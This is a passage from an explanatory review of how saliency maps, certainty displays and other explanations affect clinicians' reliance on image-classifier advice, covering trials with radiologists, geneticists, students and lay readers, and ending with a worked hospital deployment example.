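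The hospital trial is much stronger evidence. The biased model's predictions lowered accuracy by 11.3 points (95 per cent confidence interval 7.2 to 15.5) without maps and by 9.1 points (4.9 to 13.2) with them. Jabbour and colleagues estimated the benefit of the maps at 2.3 points (−2.7 to 7.2), so the maps may have prevented part of the harm or slightly increased it. Even the upper end of that interval is well below the 11.3 points needed to restore the clinicians' unaided accuracy.

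The geneticists' confidence ratings are weak evidence that maps can make doctors more wary. When the network was wrong, confidence fell by 0.15 points on the five-point scale with maps and by 0.06 without them. When it was right, confidence rose by 0.41 with maps and by 0.30 without them. Both differences are in the desired direction, but the variation between participants was large. The extra doubt also didn't lead to noticeably better diagnoses, perhaps because the geneticists had to make a choice even when they would normally have asked for more information about the patient.

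### Why highlighted bones did not rescue accuracy

The maps in the hospital trial should have been unusually good warnings, because they marked parts of the radiograph irrelevant to the diagnosis. One biased model predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for any patient aged 80 or over. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* shows an example in which the researchers trained a network to predict age and presented its output as a prediction of pneumonia. The map highlighted the collarbones, chest bones and spine, where low bone density is a sign of age. The patient did not have pneumonia, but some clinicians diagnosed it.

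Jabbour's explanation is that clinicians have to understand both the map itself and what it means. In this example, a clinician would have to notice that the highlight lay outside the lungs and know that it marked what the network had used, rather than where it had found disease. The clinician would then have to dismiss the prediction as worthless. Nothing on the map indicated age, so a clinician might see the highlighted bones without working out why they were highlighted.

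Maps also often highlight odd places when the AI is right. The neurosurgeons complained that the maps marked areas outside the tumour and only parts of its edge, with no explanation. One wondered whether a highlight meant dead tissue at the centre of the tumour, but found the map confusing because a larger area of dead tissue was not highlighted. Doctors who often see stray highlights beside correct answers have little reason to treat another one as a sign of error.

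A convincing map doesn't guarantee a correct prediction either. The neurosurgeons rated how well each map matched their own judgement, from 0 to 10. In the examples that Jin and colleagues published, one map for a correct prediction averaged only 3.1, while one for a prediction that Jin and colleagues counted as wrong averaged 6.7, although they raise a question about that tumour's true grade.

The clinicians in the hospital trial also had few chances to recognise a pattern, because each saw only three patients with biased predictions, mixed with three whose predictions came from the standard model. A developer who sorts several hundred maps may find a cluster with highlighted bones, and can then check whether those patients are old. Unsafe advice may not make doctors look harder at an explanation, either. Ud Din and colleagues cite an eye-tracking study by Nagendran, Festor and colleagues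 (2024), in which physicians paid no more attention to explanations in such cases.

A map that highlights real evidence may still fail to correct a wrong answer. One child in the geneticists' study had Kabuki syndrome, but the network gave 22q11.2 deletion syndrome a probability of 89.5 per cent. The map highlighted the eyebrows, which can have a characteristic appearance in Kabuki syndrome. Geneticists who saw the map were less confident in the wrong answer than those who did not, but their accuracy fell further. The team's expert thought many clinicians might not know the eyebrow sign, and that the child's nose resembled those of people with 22q11.2 deletion syndrome.

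## How the reader's expertise alters the effect

Two kinds of expertise affect how people read a saliency map. One is knowledge of the subject, such as knowing the eyebrow sign of Kabuki syndrome. The other is knowledge of how the network and the map work, and few readers have both.

### Knowing the disease and knowing the method

A radiologist can see that the red patch on the pneumothorax map covers a chest drain, and knows that a drain is a treatment rather than a sign of the disease. A machine-learning engineer may not recognise the drain at all. But the engineer knows that the map is too coarse to separate the drain from the edge of the lung beside it. The two readers would notice different things on other maps too:

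| What the map shows | Reader who knows the disease | Reader who knows the method |
|---|---|---|
| Highlighted collarbones for "pneumonia" | Sees that the place is implausible | May see nothing odd |
| Crisp outlines from guided backpropagation | May take them for anatomy the network relied on | Knows that random weights can produce them |
| No highlight on a dark pocket of air, in Integrated Gradients | May conclude that the network ignored the air | Suspects the black baseline |
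| A bright patch for a finding with a very low score | May take it for a lesion | Checks the colour scale and the score |

Specialists don't always notice which kind of explanation they are seeing. Sümer and colleagues found that the geneticists' ratings of the saliency maps correlated strongly with their ratings of the scores for facial regions, and that their written comments used the terms for the two interchangeably. The comments suggest that the geneticists did not tell the two apart, although the correlation alone could also mean that they found both equally useful.

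Specialists may also misunderstand a saliency map without realizing it, which gives them little reason to ask what it means. In a study by Ud Din and colleagues, 27 ophthalmologists worked with six types of AI output, including saliency maps and influential training examples, and overrated their own understanding. How well they understood the output varied significantly by type.

### Six radiologists at three levels of experience

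The best result for saliency maps as a protection against wrong advice comes from a 2026 study in *European Radiology*. Filippo Pesapane, who also led the mammography review described earlier, ran it with six colleagues as readers, two at each of three levels of experience. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists -- and make the error more persuasive*, the radiologists read 200 mammograms unaided, with an AI's recommendations, and with the recommendations and Grad-CAM maps, in sessions at least a month apart. Without telling them, the researchers had shifted 30 per cent of the AI's recommendations by one BI-RADS category.

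In half of the altered cases, the radiologists saw the advice before deciding, and the researchers counted how often they followed it. This is the usual measure of overreliance, or automation bias. In the other half, the radiologists made their own reading first, and the researchers counted how often they gave up a correct reading for the altered recommendation. The table shows both percentages.

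| Readers and display | Advice first | Own reading first |
|---|---|---|
| All six, AI only | 36.1 | 33.9 |
| All six, AI and Grad-CAM | 17.8 | 17.2 |
| Least experienced, AI only | 41.7 | 38.3 |
| Most experienced, AI only | 30.0 | 28.3 |

With maps, the least experienced pair's rate of biased decisions in altered cases fell from 41.7 to 20.0 per cent when the advice came first. The most experienced pair still made a biased decision in about one altered case in six, so the gap between the two pairs almost disappeared.

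These percentages come from few decisions. The six radiologists made 180 decisions of each kind, or 60 per experience level. The juniors' improvement, from 25 to 12, is a difference of 13 decisions, and one unusually trusting junior could account for much of it.

#### What else could explain the fall

The order of the sessions may account for part of the improvement. AuntMinnieEurope describes the three conditions as sequential, with the maps last, and mentions no variation in the order. If every radiologist followed that order, then before seeing any maps they had all worked through a session in which almost a third of the AI's advice was wrong. A month's gap makes it harder to remember a particular mammogram, but a general suspicion of the AI could easily last that long. Overreliance might then have fallen in the third session even without maps. Separating the two effects would require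 showing half of the radiologists the maps in the second session instead of the third.

The way the researchers created the errors could also have helped radiologists notice them. They altered the recommendation but not the network. If the maps still came from the unaltered network, a radiologist might have seen a strong highlight beside a falsely reassuring category, and the mismatch would have revealed the error. When a network is actually wrong, its map and its answer come from the same calculation, so this clue would often be missing.

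The benefit is also smaller in the statistical model than in the raw percentages. The odds of following wrong advice were 65 to 115 (0.57) with AI alone and 32 to 148 (0.22) with maps, a ratio of 0.38. The published odds ratio, after adjustment, is 0.56 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.44 to 0.71). Applied to the odds with AI alone, that ratio lowers the rate of following wrong advice from 36.1 per cent to about 24 per cent, rather than to 17.8.

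On the mammograms with unaltered advice, accuracy rose from 86.2 per cent unaided to 90.1 per cent with the AI and maps. That increase includes the effect of the AI's answer, so it is weak evidence about the effect of the maps.

#### Against the less favourable trials

In the trials described earlier, however, maps did not clearly protect hospital clinicians, neurosurgeons or mammogram readers when the AI was wrong. In another study that Ud Din and colleagues cite, clinicians followed 86 per cent of deliberately wrong predictions, though the explanations were SHAP values and decision rules.

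Pesapane's result is therefore a good reason to test Grad-CAM again on breast radiologists, with more readers and a varied order, but it is too small to outweigh the other trials. The researchers present it as a demonstration of the effect's direction, because half of the mammograms showed cancer and the AI was wrong far more often than a deployed system would be.

Despite the halved error rates, Pesapane later warned in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* that a map can make a wrong assessment feel more convincing.

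### How far experience protects without a map

Experience reduces overreliance on AI even when there is no saliency map. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the system credible, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The table shows the percentage of mammograms the radiologists rated correctly.

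| Experience | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7 | 19.8 |
| Moderate | 81.3 | 24.8 |
| Very experienced | 82.3 | 45.5 |

The three groups were about equally accurate when the advice was right. When it was wrong, the most experienced radiologists were more than twice as accurate as the least experienced, but still got more than half of the mammograms wrong.

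An expert can reject an implausible highlight only after looking at that part of the image, and wrong advice can change where experts look. Pesapane's essay cites a July 2026 eye-tracking study from Nottingham, in which readers' median sensitivity for cancer fell from 71 to 39 per cent when the AI wrongly reported nothing. The readers looked less often and for less time at the mammograms that contained cancer. *Automation bias in action* (2026) also found that readers' fixations were shorter, but only by 0.02 seconds, when the AI raised a false alarm.

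When a model misses a cancer, a map of positive evidence may not help a radiologist find it, because the map may not highlight the tumour. Knowing what a tumour looks like then helps only if the radiologist searches the whole image anyway.

### Accurate marks help non-specialists, at least with correct advice

Two experiments compared radiologists with doctors from internal and emergency medicine, who also look at chest radiographs but have less training in reading them. Both experiments used marks that experts had prepared or checked, rather than maps computed from a network. They therefore test a best case for a saliency map, in which the marked region corresponds to the advice.

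*Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2023) tested 222 doctors on eight cases, all with correct written advice. Some of the radiographs had an annotation showing where the condition was. The analysis covered only six cases because one radiograph was normal and had nothing to annotate, and a technical fault removed the annotation from another.

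With annotations, the accuracy of the non-radiologists rose by 5.7 per cent (p = 0.042) and that of the radiologists by 3.4 per cent (p = 0.12). Gaube and colleagues conclude that the non-radiologists benefited. The evidence that they benefited more than the radiologists is weaker, because a significant gain and a non-significant one can easily differ by chance, and the published model doesn't test that difference. On the hardest case, the annotation seemed to help the radiologists substantially too. Radiologists may have little use for annotations when a finding is easy to see.

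The non-radiologists also rated the advice 0.24 points higher on a seven-point scale when it was annotated, while the radiologists' ratings rose by a non-significant 0.11. The advice was always correct, so the experiment can't show whether annotations would also raise ratings of wrong advice.

#### When the advice is sometimes wrong

A team led from Johns Hopkins University added wrong advice in an experiment published in 2024. The participants were 132 radiologists and 88 doctors from internal or emergency medicine. Most of the radiologists were still residents, so the comparison is largely between trainees in different specialties.

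Each doctor read eight chest radiographs with advice from a simulated AI, which was correct for six and wrong for two, chosen at random. One group saw local explanations, which were boxes around the relevant parts of the radiograph. The other group saw global explanations, which showed a typical example of the proposed diagnosis beside the patient's radiograph. Three radiologists had made both kinds by hand. The table shows the doctors' accuracy in per cent.

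| Explanation | Correct advice | Wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Boxes on the radiograph | 92.8 | 23.6 |
| Typical example | 85.3 | 26.1 |

The boxes were clearly better than the examples when the advice was correct, but the small difference when it was wrong could be due to chance. The drop from 92.8 to 23.6 per cent is good evidence of overreliance, because the same radiographs appeared with correct advice for some doctors and wrong advice for others. But no group received advice without an explanation, so the experiment can't show whether the boxes caused more overreliance than the advice alone would have.

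Doctors who saw a box did worse in some cases and better in others than those who saw an example. When the AI wrongly reported pneumonia on a normal radiograph, 6 of 28 doctors who saw a box gave the right answer, compared with 11 of 28 who saw an example. When the AI described a broken rib as a lung nodule, 6 of 27 were right with a box and 2 of 31 with an example.

#### Opposite effects of stated confidence

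The AI also stated a confidence between 65 and 94 per cent. With correct advice, the two groups of doctors benefited from the boxes under opposite conditions:

| Readers | Stated confidence 65–79 per cent | Stated confidence 80–94 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | Boxes better than examples | No clear difference |
| Other doctors | No clear difference | Boxes better than examples |

The researchers suggest that high-confidence boxes especially swayed the non-radiologists, while radiologists were especially sceptical of low-confidence examples. But at high confidence the boxes were also tighter and the examples more typical, to imitate a realistic system. A tight box may have helped the non-radiologists just by leaving them less to search, whereas a radiologist could find the abnormality inside a loose one. The experiment can't separate the effect of the stated confidence from the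 effect of how tightly the box was drawn.

Saliency maps often have loose boundaries, like the low-confidence boxes, and can also mark the wrong place. The non-radiologists benefited from tight, accurate boxes, so they may not benefit in the same way from Grad-CAM.

Doctors shown boxes spent about 19 seconds on the advice, while those shown examples spent about 23. The doctors shown boxes also agreed with the advice sooner, whether it was right or wrong. The researchers call this "simple trust" and interpret it as relying on advice without checking it. It saves time when the AI is right, but may also lead a doctor to accept an error quickly.

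The radiologists were better than the other doctors at judging the advice. On a scale from −4 to 4, they rated correct advice 1.23 points more useful than wrong advice, compared with a difference of 0.39 for the other doctors. Whether the explanation used boxes or examples affected the doctors' accuracy and speed, but it made no significant difference to their ratings of usefulness or their confidence in their diagnoses, so asking them which display helped would not have revealed the effect.

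### Students and radiographers with a poor network

A map may unsettle inexperienced readers before they know what the AI has concluded. Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, tested this with 54 student radiographers and 40 qualified ones. Radiographers take the images, and some also report on them. Each participant looked for abnormalities in three X-ray examinations of the arm or hand, randomly assigned from a set of 21. A ResNet-152 had classified only 12 of the 21 correctly.

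The participants answered first without help, then after seeing a heat map, and again after seeing the AI's diagnosis and percentage confidence. The table shows their average accuracy in per cent.

| Readers and cases | Alone | After the map | After the diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, all cases | 49.9 | 45.6 | 54.3 |
| Students, AI wrong | 59.0 | 53.3 | 49.4 |
| Radiographers, all cases | 57.4 | 57.5 | 64.9 |
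| Radiographers, AI wrong | 68.6 | 65.5 | 64.3 |

The students' accuracy fell by 4.3 points after they saw the map alone, while the radiographers' hardly changed. When the AI was wrong, the students' accuracy fell by 9.6 points over the whole sequence and the radiographers' by 4.3. The groups' accuracy did not differ significantly under any condition, so this pattern only tentatively suggests that students are easier to mislead.

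There is better evidence that students changed their minds more often than radiographers. Students reported doing so after 23.5 per cent of the maps, compared with 14.3 per cent for radiographers. They reconsidered without changing their answer after a further 19.8 per cent, compared with 11.0 per cent for radiographers. Both differences were statistically significant. Students who are unsure where to look may treat any highlight as a correction.

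For examinations with an abnormality, the participants' overall accuracy fell from 65.9 to 57.6 per cent after they saw the map (p = 0.015), then rose to 72.4 per cent after they saw the diagnosis. One possible reason for the fall is that a highlight on a wrist could belong to "abnormal" or "normal", so from the map alone the participants had to guess what the network had concluded as well as whether it was right.

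The later recovery doesn't prove that a diagnosis is a better explanation than a map. Participants always saw the map first. They answered for a single image after each map, but for the whole examination after the diagnosis, when they had already seen every view. Many also used a mobile phone, which may help explain their low unaided accuracy.

On a scale from 0 to 5, average trust fell during the study from 4.1 to 3.4 among the students and from 3.9 to 3.2 among the radiographers. Some participants left before the final rating, so the averages don't cover exactly the same people. But the drop makes it more plausible that the radiologists in Pesapane's study grew suspicious of the AI before they saw any maps.

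### People without specialist training

Almost anyone can tell whether a saliency map highlights the right part of a photograph of everyday objects. Selvaraju and colleagues relied on this ability in two trials with crowd workers. In the first, 43 workers were asked which object in a photograph a map was explaining, and they were right 61 per cent of the time with Guided Grad-CAM and 44 per cent with guided backpropagation. In the second, 54 workers compared maps from two networks that had both given the correct answer, and they tended to rate the more accurate network as more reliable.

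These trials show that lay readers can get useful information from a map, but the workers could judge a network's reliability only by how sensible its maps looked. That worked for those two networks, but it could easily fail for a network whose map highlights the object while its prediction relies on the wrong property of that object. The comparison of Grad-CAM with HiResCAM also showed that the map that looks more focused can be the less faithful one.

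Predicting a network's answers for new images is a harder test of understanding. Alqaraawi and colleagues gave people this test in 2020, using LRP maps. The maps helped participants learn some of the features the network was sensitive to, but were of very limited help in making predictions. Knowing that a network responds to a horse's legs, for example, doesn't tell anyone how it will classify a photograph where the legs are partly hidden.

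In 2021, Nguyen and colleagues tested 320 lay users and 11 experts on images of everyday objects and dog breeds. Attribution maps were no more effective overall than showing people the most similar training images. On dog breeds, people who worked with the AI and its maps did worse than the AI alone. Most people can't name the feature that separates two similar terriers, so a highlight on the dog's head looks equally convincing for either breed. Similarly, lay readers of a medical image can see that a highlight is on the lung but not whether the lung looks diseased.

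Experience with machine learning doesn't necessarily help readers spot a faulty model from its saliency maps. Many participants in Adebayo and colleagues' second study had trained models themselves, yet the group as a whole didn't reject the faulty dog classifier when shown its SmoothGrad maps.

### Who is likely to make which mistake

The trials suggest that a map misleads different readers in different ways, though the strength of the evidence varies a good deal:

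| Reader | Likely mistake | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Student or junior doctor | Giving up a correct answer because of a highlight or wrong advice | Moderate for wrong advice, weak for the map itself |
| Doctor from another specialty | Accepting a precise mark without checking the diagnosis | Weak, and based on hand-drawn boxes |
| Experienced specialist | Following a plausible error, or overrating their own understanding of the map | Good for following errors, limited for understanding |
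| Lay reader | Taking a highlight on the right object as proof of sound reasoning | Moderate for everyday photographs, hardly any for medical images |
| Machine-learning developer | Missing that a highlighted region makes no medical sense | Mostly inferred from what developers aren't trained to see |

Subject expertise clearly offers some protection against wrong advice, but it is much less certain that a map adds to that protection. Only one trial here compared computed maps across levels of medical experience and found a large benefit, and it had two radiologists at each level. The effect of expertise in machine learning is even harder to assess, because people with experience of models usually know less about medicine. Researchers could test it by teaching one of two similar groups of radiologists how Grad-CAM works and giving both groups the same cases, including some that the network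 gets wrong.

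## Deciding when to show a map and what to put beside it

Whoever builds or buys an image classifier has to decide whether to show a saliency map never, on request, or with every prediction. For most diagnostic tools, the evidence favours showing a map on request, but only after the reader has recorded an unaided reading and seen how certain the network is. This conclusion is partly an inference, because the trials compare kinds of display rather than these three policies.

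### A map, a written explanation or both

In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) gave 85 doctors and medical students 80 chest X-rays each. Most participants had some training in reading X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each X-ray came with a finding suggested by an AI, which was right 70 per cent of the time. A quarter of the suggestions appeared alone, a quarter with a Grad-CAM map, a quarter with a written explanation, and a quarter with both.

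Across all the X-rays, accuracy did not differ significantly between the four displays. But when the AI was wrong, accuracy with text alone was 6.2 percentage points lower than with a map alone and 7.3 points lower than with text and a map together. This is a reason to add a map to a written explanation, but not to an answer shown without an explanation.

Three radiologists had also rated how clinically accurate each explanation was. Readers did best with the map and text together when a good explanation accompanied a right answer or a poor one accompanied a wrong answer. The paper gives two figures for the resulting gain in accuracy over no explanation, 4.3 and 6.3 points. When the quality of the map didn't match the answer, a map alone lowered accuracy by 4.9 points. A buyer can check for this mismatch by asking radiologists to rate maps for a sample of right and wrong predictions. If the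 maps look equally convincing for both, they can't help a reader tell right predictions from wrong ones.

The participants' preferences were a poor guide to safety:

| Display | Average rank (1 is best) | Seconds per X-ray |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 1.85 | 42.8 |
| Map and text | 2.05 | 43.1 |
| No explanation | 2.98 | 36.0 |
| Map | 3.11 | 39.6 |

Participants ranked text highest, although it made them more likely to accept wrong answers. They also judged the AI with maps to be 17 per cent less accurate than the AI with text, but the two were equally accurate.

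Written explanations can mislead patients too. Xu, Duhaime and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, tested 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians on images of skin disease. According to Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026), a wrong AI answer lowered lay people's accuracy by 14.6 per cent on its own and by 21.1 per cent with an explanation from a language model. The physicians resisted such explanations better, but the explanations didn't make them significantly more accurate than the AI's answer alone did.

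### Certainty, boxes and reports

In October 2026, Khan, Adams and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring clinician interpretability of AI decision support systems for surgical anatomy recognition*, published a survey of 47 neurosurgeons. The surgeons saw a still image from pituitary surgery on which an AI had outlined the anatomy, and rated five aids to understanding the outlines. These are the average ratings out of 5:

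| Aid | Rating |
|---|---|
| Map of the AI's certainty at each point | 4.18 |
| Certainty score for each structure | 4.08 |
| Score for similarity to the training images | 3.80 |
| Two similar training images | 3.68 |
| Saliency map | 3.62 |

The surgeons rated both certainty displays significantly higher than the saliency map, but the differences among the bottom three could be due to chance. One surgeon complained that a saliency map shows where the AI is looking "but not whether it's confident about its predictions".

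The displays were illustrations with invented values, so the surgeons were rating the idea of each aid. A real certainty score could be badly wrong, and a surgeon would still need to know how to act on it. One asked whether 75 per cent was enough to drill next to the carotid artery. A certainty map requires a network that labels each point in the image. A chest classifier produces only one probability per finding, so it can provide a certainty score but not a certainty map.

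In May 2026, Wagner and Schlippe (2026), in *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, reported a survey of 33 physicians, 15 per cent of whom were still medical students. They rated eight kinds of explanation, and no explanation, from 1 to 5. Four of the nine displays show the pattern:

| Quality | Heat map | No explanation | Box around the disease | Box and written report |
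|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understandable | 2.73 | 3.24 | 3.67 | 4.18 |
| Complete | 2.03 | 1.85 | 2.91 | 3.91 |
| Speeds up diagnosis | 2.06 | 2.64 | 3.36 | 3.82 |
| Usable in practice | 2.42 | 2.64 | 3.55 | 3.88 |

The physicians rated the heat map worse than no explanation on everything except completeness. But they still made errors with the displays they rated highly. Half of the participants trusted false AI diagnoses, and even with the box and report, 32 per cent of diagnoses were false and another 20 per cent partly false. The heat map led to the most false diagnoses, but this is weak evidence against heat maps in particular, because each display came with only one correct and one incorrect case, and some cases may have been harder.

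### Images altered to change the answer

A counterfactual image is a copy of the original, altered so that the network makes a different prediction. For a prediction of pneumonia, the copy might show the same chest with clearer lungs. Comparing the two images can show what kind of change affects the prediction, as well as where.

*GANterfactual* produces these images with two networks, one that makes healthy-looking radiographs look like pneumonia and one that does the reverse. To encourage changes in the classifier's answer, training penalises the squared differences between its probabilities and the target ones. If the target probabilities are (0, 1) and the classifier gives (0.3, 0.7), the penalty is 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.18. With this penalty, 94.7 per cent of the altered images changed the classifier's answer, compared with 37.8 per cent without it.

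In the accompanying trial, 118 online participants, only eight of whom had experience in healthcare, tried to predict the classifier's answer for 12 radiographs. They saw counterfactual images, LRP maps or maps from LIME, which marks the segments of an image that most affect the prediction. Those who saw counterfactuals predicted the answers much better, by about 1.5 standard deviations, and described the classifier's reasoning more accurately.

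The task favoured counterfactuals, though. If the altered lungs looked clearer than the original, the classifier had almost certainly answered "pneumonia", so participants could work out its answer from the direction of the change. A doctor already knows the classifier's answer and needs to judge whether it is right, which the trial didn't test. The trial also had no group without explanations.

*The Effect of Counterfactuals on Reading Chest X-rays* came closer to a doctor's task. In this 2023 study, two radiologists rated their confidence in 240 predictions, half of them false alarms. They saw each prediction once with three pixel-level maps and once with a short video that gradually removed the features the network had used. The video raised confidence in correct predictions by 0.15 points on a five-point scale (p = 0.01), but it didn't lower confidence in false alarms. It did help explain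 some mistakes, such as when the network had confused an implanted port with a mass and the video showed the port shrinking.

### Making readers compare before they accept

Some designs are meant to reduce overreliance by giving readers something to compare with the AI's answer. In the simplest, readers record their own reading before they see the AI's. Xu and colleagues found that showing the AI's suggestion first led to worse outcomes for both lay people and physicians when the AI was wrong. The benefit of reading first may be small for specialists, since it made little difference to how often wrong advice misled the six radiologists in Pesapane's study.

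#### Maps for opposing diagnoses

In *From Oracular to Judicial*, Cabitza, Famiglini and colleagues (2025) had 16 spine surgeons and radiologists diagnose 18 difficult X-rays on their own, then showed them one map for "fracture" and one for "no fracture", without a recommended answer. The paper reports that overall accuracy rose by 0.24 and that experienced readers improved significantly on complex cases (p = 0.045). Less experienced readers benefited less, possibly because two maps were too much to take in. The study compared readers only with their own first answers, so it can't separate the effect of the maps from that of a second look, or show that two maps work better than ordinary advice.

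The maps also have to be worth comparing. Pe and colleagues tested several methods for this design by removing the most and least important pixels and measuring the change in the network's confidence. HiResCAM scored 0.143, compared with 0.005 for a random map. But HiResCAM's "no fracture" map covered 13 per cent of the area that radiologists marked as fractured, so a reader shouldn't treat the two maps as marking diseased and healthy bone.

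#### Similar cases

Similar cases let a reader compare the patient with people whose diagnosis is known. Ud Din and colleagues found that explanations based on examples or medical concepts improved clinicians' opinions and performance in several studies, whereas saliency maps mostly improved opinions. But examples can also make a wrong prediction more persuasive. *Proto-Caps* describes a test in which six radiologists diagnosed lung nodules using the AI's prediction, scores for the nodule's features, and example images of those features. The explanations raised accuracy when the prediction was right but tended to increase errors when it was wrong.

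A safer display would include similar cases with different diagnoses. For a suspected pneumothorax, it could show one patient with air around the lung and one with a drain but no remaining air. If every example shares the AI's diagnosis, the reader has no alternative to compare it with.

#### Evidence for and against

The reader can also choose which diagnosis to examine. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI! Hypothesis-driven decision support* (2023) sketches a tool for skin lesions that narrows seven diagnoses to three, lists evidence for and against each, and leaves the final decision to the doctor. In its example, the lesion's position on the back and occasional bleeding support basal cell carcinoma, while its asymmetric shape and itchiness count against that diagnosis.

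Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Visual Evaluative AI*, built a tool that finds such features in images of skin lesions and calculates their weight of evidence. In its usual form, this is

log₂ [(share with the feature among patients with the diagnosis) / (share among patients without it)].

A feature found in 60 per cent of melanomas and 15 per cent of other lesions has a weight of log₂(60/15) = 2. One found in 10 per cent of melanomas and 40 per cent of other lesions has a weight of log₂(10/40) = −2. Unlike a patch of colour on a saliency map, each weight belongs to a named feature that a dermatologist can look for.

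Explanations that contrast the AI's choice with the one a person would probably make may also help people learn. In an experiment with 628 participants, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues found that, compared with ordinary explanations, these improved people's ability to decide on their own without reducing their accuracy.

Showing alternative diagnoses doesn't always make advice safer. *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy* reports a 2026 study in which a language model gave radiologists either step-by-step reasoning or a list of possible diagnoses. The list made them more likely to follow wrong suggestions. An alternative diagnosis therefore needs testing like any other part of the display.

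### No map, on request or by default

Readers should not be shown a map if it fails the checks on the trained network, or if its cells are too large for the findings that matter. If readers need to know where the disease is, a network trained to outline it is a better choice. Developers can still use the maps to look for shortcuts.

Showing a map only on request suits specialists who want to investigate a disagreement with the AI. The neurosurgeons in Jin and colleagues' study were more likely to want a map in that situation. Waiting for a request also saves time, since a map added 3.6 seconds per X-ray in Kayser and colleagues' study, which would add up to 12 minutes over 200 X-rays.

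Maps should be shown by default only if tests with the people who will use them support it. The buyer should compare how these users perform with the same network, with and without maps, and include enough of the network's wrong answers to measure the harm. *Explainable AI for medical imaging* (2021) provides a useful model for the test. Each block of eight radiographs contained two correct findings, two correct all-clears, two false alarms and two missed cases.

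The buyer then has to weight the results by how often the network is right in practice. If it is right with probability p, and the map adds g points to readers' accuracy when it is right and costs h points when it is wrong, the net effect is

p × g − (1 − p) × h.

Suppose g is 1 and h is 5. If the network is right 90 per cent of the time, the map adds 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 points. At 80 per cent, it subtracts 0.2 points. Missed disease usually matters more than a false alarm, so the buyer should also count the two separately.

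### One radiograph from test to caption

Suppose a hospital wants to use the ResNet-50 chest classifier, which its developers have retrained because it responded to chest drains. They check its Grad-CAM maps for pneumothorax and get these invented results:

| Check | Result | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Randomise all the weights | Correlation with the original maps falls to 0.04 | The maps depend on training |
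| Remove the marked pixels | Deletion area of 0.30, against 0.55 in random order | The marked regions affect the prediction |
| Add a drain to 200 radiographs without pneumothorax | 8 predictions change, against 6 after random edits | A drain alone rarely changes the answer |
| Compare with radiologists' outlines | The peak hits 46 per cent, against 41 for an average outline | The maps are poor at locating the air |

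The maps pass the first three checks, so the hospital offers them on request. Because of the last result, it doesn't offer them as a way to find the air.

A radiologist opens a new radiograph, sees a drain at the top of the left lung but no air around the lung, and records "no pneumothorax". The screen shows the network's answer, "pneumothorax, 91 per cent", only after the radiologist has recorded this finding. Beside the answer, it shows how often similar predictions were correct. Of 200 earlier radiographs to which the network gave probabilities between 85 and 95 per cent, 176 showed a pneumothorax, or 88 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval about 83 to 92).

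This figure holds only where pneumothorax is about as common as it was in those tests. If pneumothorax was present in 20 per cent of the test radiographs but only 5 per cent of the hospital's, the same result would mean a probability of about 61 per cent. The hospital therefore has to recalculate the figure using data from its own patients. Khan and colleagues add that such probabilities show how ambiguous an image is to the network, not how familiar it is, so the screen also needs a warning for unusual images.

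The radiologist disagrees with the network and asks for the map. The class score is 2.3, made up of 6.0 from cells that support a pneumothorax, −2.9 from cells that count against it, and a bias of −0.8. The map shows only the supporting cells and peaks at 3.1, at the top of the left lung. The map for the runner-up, fluid around the lung, which has a probability of 40 per cent, appears next to it on the same scale of 0 to 8 and peaks at 1.4, at the base of the lung. The two maps mark different places, so the highlight at the top doesn't appear for every finding. A patient can have both conditions, so the runner-up map isn't evidence against a pneumothorax. To see that evidence, the radiologist can switch to a map of the negative cells.

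The caption reads:

> **The coloured areas raised the pneumothorax score.** This Grad-CAM map uses the last layer of ResNet-50 and the class score before the sigmoid. It shows only positive values, on a scale of 0 to 8, with no colour below 1.2. It was smoothed from squares 5 cm wide and does not outline the air. It also does not show whether the network responded to air, the edge of the lung or a drain, and it cannot confirm the diagnosis. Areas without colour may still contain disease, so the original radiograph needs to be checked.

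The drain and the top of the lung fall within the same square, so the map can't settle the disagreement. The radiologist goes back to the radiograph, enlarges that area and finds a thin line where the lung has come away from the chest wall. The radiologist changes the diagnosis because of this line and notes it in the report. If the radiologist hadn't found the line, the right response would have been to keep the first reading and ask for another view or a colleague's opinion.

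The system stores both readings, and the hospital later compares them with follow-up scans. If radiologists introduce more errors than they correct after opening the map, the hospital should remove the map and test the display again.
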